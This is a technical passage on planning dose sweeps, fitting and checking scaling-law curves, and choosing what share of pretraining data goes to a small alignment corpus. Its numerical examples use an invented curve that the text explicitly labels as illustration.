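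Heineman and colleagues also found a way to identify noisy tests from a single training run, so a developer can discard the noisiest ones after that run. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten initializations and ten data orders, and compared the variation between runs with the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, the two were closely related, with an R-squared of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order. Averaging a model's score over its last checkpoints also removes some noise, but not the part that comes from the initialization, which all those checkpoints share.

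Only the zero dose and the planned share need doubling, to six seeds each. With three seeds at each of the other four doses, the sweep takes 24 runs, which is enough to test for a 5-point change at the planned share. The loss measurements determine the shape of the curve.

### Branching from a checkpoint

The most effective way to save compute is to train a model without the corpus for most of the run, save a checkpoint, and continue from it at each dose. If the corpus is added only in the last tenth of the run, three initial models and 18 short branches use as much compute as 4.5 full runs, compared with 18 full runs if each model is trained from scratch.

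Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, compared sources of medical and mathematical text by training branches from a late checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each branch ran for between 2.1 and 75 billion tokens, with 10% of the tokens from the source under test. The learning rate fell to zero in every branch, which improves a model whatever the data. They therefore compared each branch with a control of the same length trained only on the ordinary mixture, and a dose sweep needs the same kind of control.

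Their results also show that testing only one branch length can mislead. In short branches, web text rephrased by a language model helped more on medical questions than web text selected for quality. In longer branches the order reversed, perhaps because the rephrased text was less varied. A developer who compares two alignment corpora only in short branches could likewise choose the one that helps less in longer training.

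A branch measures only the effect of documents that arrive late, so it can't detect the benefit of early exposure. Minder and colleagues found that this benefit, measured on risky choices, grew from about 4 points in their smaller models to 19 in their larger ones. The corpus share also differs, since 1% of a branch covering the last tenth of training is 0.1% of the whole run. Branching is a good design if the target model will also get the corpus late, but not otherwise.

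Using a single initial model would reduce the compute further, to 2.7 full runs, but all the branches would share that model's peculiarities. Their results would agree closely, and the developer would underestimate how much the result might change with another initial model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, attribute 49% of the variance in a safety score to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Repeating only the post-training of one model cannot replace new pretraining seeds, because it misses the variance between pretraining runs.

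### Other ways to save runs

Several experiments can also share one run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the data for ten unrelated experiments into a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. It reproduced several earlier findings about memorization and poisoning, and it tested for interactions between the experiments and found only negligible ones.

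A developer could adapt this by dividing the corpus into six topics and giving each a different dose in the same run. Over six runs, the doses rotate so that every topic gets each dose once. This takes a third as many runs as the full sweep and produces a separate curve for each topic. But alignment topics are probably not independent. Documents about honesty may also teach the model something about accepting shutdown, so a topic with no documents of its own may not have a true zero dose. The design also can't measure how overall behavior depends on the size of the corpus, because the total is the same in every run.

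If the developer only needs to decide whether to include the corpus at a share already chosen, six runs are enough to measure the loss, three without the corpus and three at the planned share. Like the designs that put every source at its cap or at zero, this one doesn't show the shape of the curve, so the developer can't tell whether half as many documents would have done nearly as well.

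## Fitting the curve, checking it and choosing a share

When the 18 runs of the second sweep finish, the developer has three losses at each of six doses: 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3%. The examples below assume that these losses follow the invented smooth curve

loss = 2 + 0.5 × (*h* + 0.001)^(−0.1)

with seed noise of 0.01 nats. All the numbers computed from it are illustrations, not findings.

### Several formulas, one set of runs

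Nobody knows in advance which formula is right near zero, so the developer should fit several to the same runs. It helps to write each one as the zero-dose loss *L*₀ minus a gain:

| Formula | Gain at share *h* |
|---|---|
| Exponential | *K* × (1 − e^(−*sh*)) |
| Power law with an offset | *C* × [*ε*^(−*γ*) − (*h* + *ε*)^(−*γ*)] |
| Additive law, short form | *A* × *h*^*γ*/(*h*₀^*γ* + *h*^*γ*) |

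In the last row, *A* is the largest possible gain and *h*₀ is the share that produces half of it. All three gains are zero at a share of zero, so the zero-dose runs directly measure *L*₀, the curve's value at that point. Runs at other doses can't replace them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the forecast error from an uncertain exponent grows with logarithmic distance from the measured range, and zero is infinitely far from every other share on a logarithmic scale.

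The average of three zero-dose runs still has a standard error of 0.006 nats, so including those runs in the fit as ordinary data is better than forcing the curve through their average.

Fitting programs usually start from a guess at the parameters and adjust it step by step until no small change improves the fit. Different starting guesses can produce different fitted parameters, as Que and colleagues found with the D-CPT law.

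Even thousands of starting points may not be enough to find the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined the standard way of fitting laws that predict loss from model size and training tokens. On four published sets of runs, the best fit from 3,125 starting points had a fitting error 2% to 180% above the true minimum. On one set, a grid of only 32 starting points did better.

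For a single small corpus, the developer can avoid the problem by searching over a grid of values for *ε* and *γ*. Once these two are fixed, the offset power law is linear in *L*₀ and *C*, so ordinary linear regression finds the best values of both. The developer can try 200 values each of *ε* and *γ*, run all 40,000 regressions in seconds, and keep every fit that is nearly as good as the best. The same method works for the other two formulas.

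Laws that cover many sources at once have too many constants for this. Shukor and colleagues fitted up to 37 constants using random starting points and a search that jumps between local minima.

### An interval for the offset

The best fit is one of many that are consistent with the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other fits that matched the runs at least as well as the one the standard method returned, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits. They extrapolated to larger models, but extrapolating to smaller shares has the same weakness.

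For a small corpus, the offset needs the most careful checking, because it sets where the curve bends. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) describes a suitable method, the profile likelihood. The developer fixes the offset at one value, refits the other constants, and records how much worse the fit becomes. Repeating this over a range of offsets gives an interval of values consistent with the data. If the noise is roughly normal and its size is known, the 95% interval contains every offset for which the sum of squared errors, divided by the noise variance, is less than 3.84 above its minimum.

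The table shows this method applied to the six-dose sweep and to a sweep at ordinary large shares. Each sweep has three runs per dose, and the average losses lie exactly on the invented curve, whose true offset is 0.1%.

| Doses in the sweep | 95% interval for the offset | Predicted gain at 0.1% (true gain 0.067 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3% | 0.05 to 0.35% | 0.055 to 0.08 nats |
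| 0, 10, 30, 50% | 0.004% to almost 10% | 0.01 to 0.16 nats |

The six-dose sweep determines the gain at the planned share fairly well, even though it leaves the offset uncertain by a factor of seven. Fitting the large shares barely constrains the offset, and the predicted gain varies by a factor of about 15. A developer who reported only the best fit would hide this uncertainty.

Resampling is a common alternative. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) resampled its runs with replacement to make 1,500 artificial datasets and refitted the law to each. In a sweep of 18 runs, about 4% of these datasets would contain no zero-dose runs, so the developer should resample separately within each dose. But with only three runs per dose, this makes the standard errors about 18% too small.

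All these intervals assume that the formula is right. If the true curve isn't exponential, fitting an exponential can still give a narrow interval around a wrong answer, so the formula needs to be tested separately.

### Leaving out the lowest doses

Ye and colleagues split their mixtures at random, fitting their law to 24 and testing it on the other eight. Each test mixture had close neighbours among the 24, so the test shows only that the law can interpolate between grid points. It can't show whether the law holds for shares between 0 and 12.5%, because neither group has a run in that range.

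A random split would also be a poor test for the six-dose sweep. If the developer holds out four of the 18 runs at random, the chance that they include all three runs at 0.03% is about one in 200. In nearly every other split, the developer fits the formula to runs at the same doses as the held-out runs, so the test mostly measures seed noise.

A later step in Ye and colleagues' method would be even riskier. For their RedPajama experiment, they trained small models on 40 mixtures, fitted the law to different groups of 20, and kept the group that gave the lowest error on all 40. In a dose sweep with few low-dose runs, this could leave out of the fit the runs that don't match the formula.

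The better test is to leave out all the runs at the lowest doses. *M3* (2026), which presents a model of financial market data, used a similar test for model size. The researchers had fitted a scaling law to 20 runs, with five model sizes each trained on four amounts of data. They removed all four runs of one size, refitted the law to the other 16, and predicted the missing losses.

For a small corpus, the developer sets aside every run at 0.03% and 0.1%, fits each formula to the remaining runs, including those at zero dose, and predicts the losses of the runs set aside. The table shows the result on the invented curve.

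| Formula | Doses used in the fit | Predicted loss at 0.1% | Predicted loss at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | – | 2.931 | 2.972 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of the share | 0.3, 1% | 2.945 | 3.028 |
| Exponential | 0, 0.3, 1, 3% | 2.950 | 2.978 |
| Additive law, short form | 0, 0.3, 1, 3% | 2.925 | 2.963 |
| Power law with a free offset | 0, 0.3, 1, 3% | 2.931 | 2.972 |

The straight line's failure is the most instructive, because it doesn't show at the higher doses. Fitted at 0.3% and 1%, the line predicts the loss at 3% to within 0.001 nats, so a developer who looked only at those three doses would think it excellent. At 0.1% its prediction is 0.014 nats too high, an error that noise could easily hide. At 0.03% it predicts 3.028 nats, which is above the zero-dose loss of 2.998. The pure power law failed in the same way. A line in the logarithm of the share must eventually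 exceed the zero-dose loss, because it rises without limit as the share falls. This one does so below a share of about 0.047%.

The exponential fits poorly even before the test. It misses the losses at 0.3% and 1%, which were used to fit it, by 0.016 nats in opposite directions, nearly three times the standard error of each average.

The additive law is off by 0.006 nats at 0.1% and 0.009 at 0.03%. These errors are too small to detect with three seeds, so the law passes the test. The offset power law also passes, but it is exact here only because the invented curve has the same form. The developer can keep both laws, refit them to all six doses after the test, and include the difference between their predictions in the uncertainty.

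If no formula passes, the developer still has measured gains at five doses. Interpolating between the gains at the two doses on either side of the planned share is safer than using a formula that failed.

### Signs that the fit has failed

Some failures are visible without a separate test.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas agree above 1% but diverge below it | The runs don't determine the shape at low doses | Add runs where the predictions differ most |
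| The offset is close to the smallest non-zero dose | The curve bends at or below that dose, or the choice of doses has determined the offset | Add a lower dose and see whether the offset follows it down |
| Measured losses at the low doses all lie on one side of the curve | The high doses have determined the shape | Refit without the highest dose, or use a more flexible formula |
| The loss stays flat over several doses and then drops | There may be a threshold | Add runs between the last flat dose and the first low loss |
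| The predicted loss exceeds the zero-dose loss | The formula breaks down near zero | Don't use it below the lowest dose it has passed |

The D-CPT law may be a published example of an offset that depends on the doses chosen, since its typical offset of 0.1 matches the smallest non-zero share in the main grid. Que and colleagues tried two variants of the law, which explained 97.8% and 98.0% of the variation in the specialized loss, compared with 98.0% for the original. One variant, which used the offset in two places instead of one, scored very slightly higher than the original. These scores are too close to determine how the offset should enter the formula.

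Errors that all fall on one side of the curve are weaker evidence, because with three low doses, chance alone would put all three on the same side about a quarter of the time. The pattern is convincing when the errors are also larger than the standard error, or when they grow steadily as the dose falls.

### Why minimizing average loss discards a small corpus

A good curve doesn't yet give a share. The usual last step, minimizing an average of the losses on all sources, goes wrong for a small corpus. Suppose that alignment documents make up 0.1% of the evaluation text. A 0.1% dose lowers their loss by 0.067 nats, which lowers the average by

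0.001 × 0.067 ≈ 0.00007 nats

Seed noise of 0.01 nats is about 150 times larger than this change in the average. Detecting the change would take about 350,000 seeds per dose, according to the formula for planning seeds.

Even with perfect measurements, a developer who minimized the average loss would leave the corpus out. Including it takes 0.1% of the tokens from the other sources, which raises their loss slightly. If 0.5 nats of that loss falls as a power law in the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.3 as a plausible illustration, the increase is 0.00015 nats. That is more than twice the benefit of including the corpus, so the average loss rises and the share that minimizes it is exactly zero.

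Giving equal weight to web text, code, books and the alignment corpus has the opposite effect. The same curve then gives a best share of about 12%, four times the largest dose in the sweep. In both cases the weights determined the best share, and the developer chose them for reasons unrelated to how much alignment data the model needs.

The mixing method in Olmix can hide the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the exact minimum of the fitted formula was not the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, so they added a penalty for moving away from the natural shares. The penalty becomes infinitely steep as any share approaches zero, so the method never drops a source entirely. A small corpus would keep a share close to its natural one, but that share mostly reflects how many documents the developer had.

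Chen and colleagues got better mixtures by fitting a separate formula to each of their 52 tasks than by fitting one formula to the average (0.765 against 0.774 bits per byte). A developer with an alignment corpus should likewise fit the loss on that corpus separately, however they use the losses afterwards.

### Rules for choosing a share

One alternative is to fit the law to a loss that reflects the desired effect. Shukor and colleagues fitted theirs to the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset for training assistants that was not among their training sources. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture that minimized this loss and another on the mixture that minimized the average loss. The first scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second scored 32%. The loss on human-written essays about AI behavior, which the sweep already measures, could also serve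 as a target.

A separate target needs a limit on the harm to everything else, because the loss on the small corpus usually keeps falling as its share rises. When Que and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on chemistry, they allowed the loss on general text to rise by at most 3%. They used their law to calculate that the largest acceptable share of chemistry was 92.4%. In training runs, the general loss was just under the limit at 92.4% and over it at 93%.

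This kind of limit rarely matters for a corpus that makes up 0.1% of the mixture, because the corpus takes so little from the other sources. The documents usually run out first.

The simplest rule is a minimum share. The developer reserves 0.1% of the mixture for the corpus and optimizes the rest as usual. This prevents the optimization from dropping the corpus to improve the average. But the developer sets the minimum without using the dose curve, so the share may include documents that add little, or it may be slightly too small to produce a large gain.

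If the developer can state a goal, a better rule is to use the smallest share that meets it. Suppose the goal is a gain of 0.1 nats. On the true curve this takes a share of 0.19%, and the fits inside the 95% interval for the offset put it between 0.15% and 0.22%. A cautious developer would choose 0.22%, which meets the goal even under the least favorable of these fits.

The developer then has to check whether the corpus is large enough for that share. In the 5-trillion-token target run, 0.22% is 11 billion tokens, or 22 passes over the 500-million-token corpus. The sweep used each document at most once, so it doesn't support a prediction at 22 passes. The developer would have to write more documents, lower the goal, or measure the effect of repetition first.

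Loss is convenient to target but is seldom the real goal. If the purpose is to make the model accept shutdown, the target should be a rate of misaligned choices after post-training, such as no more than 15%. Behavioral scores are noisier than loss, so the interval for the required dose will be wider and a cautious choice of dose will be higher.

### The confirmation run

The last check is to train a larger model at the chosen share, alongside a zero-dose run of the same size. A model with about 1 billion parameters is large enough to reveal many failures and takes far less compute to train than the target. Both runs should use the target's schedule for the corpus and, as far as possible, its number of passes.

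The developer should compare the gain rather than the loss, because much of the error in a predicted loss is the same for both runs and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. These errors can be large. Ye and colleagues found that the losses they predicted for their 1-billion-parameter models were consistently too low. When Shukor and colleagues extended their additive law to larger models, its predictions were off by 0.3% on one web source and 4.5% on Wikipedia. At a loss of 3 nats, 4.5% is 0.13 nats, twice the gain that the developer hopes to confirm.

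The prediction has to be written down before the runs start. For a 0.1% share, the predicted gain from the sweep is 0.067 nats, with a standard error of about 0.006. Measuring the gain with one pair of runs, each with seed noise of 0.01 nats, adds a standard error of 0.014. If the gain doesn't depend on model size, the measured gain should fall between about 0.04 and 0.10 nats 95% of the time.

If the gain is below 0.04 nats, the developer should reject the prediction. They should then run a short sweep at the larger size, with the zero dose, the planned share and a share several times higher, rather than use the failed curve to choose a higher share. If only the higher share has an effect, the curve has a different shape at this size. If neither share has an effect, the corpus may not be worth including.

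A gain above 0.10 nats is welcome, but it also contradicts the sweep. The larger model may have crossed a threshold that the proxies did not reach, and a smaller share might be enough.

Poor tuning of the proxies could cause either result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 million parameters upward with many combinations of learning rate and other settings. With four combinations per size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. Their experiments varied model size, not the data mixture, so a dose sweep may need a different number of combinations. It is still worth checking whether a better learning rate changes the gain in the proxies before blaming the corpus.

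Two other results should stop the plan even if the gain is as predicted. The first is that the loss on the large sources rises beyond the limit set earlier. The second is that behavior does not change after post-training, in a test with enough questions and seeds to detect the change the developer wanted. In the second case, the sweep has correctly predicted how well the model learns to predict alignment documents, but the developer needs a different corpus or schedule rather than a different share.
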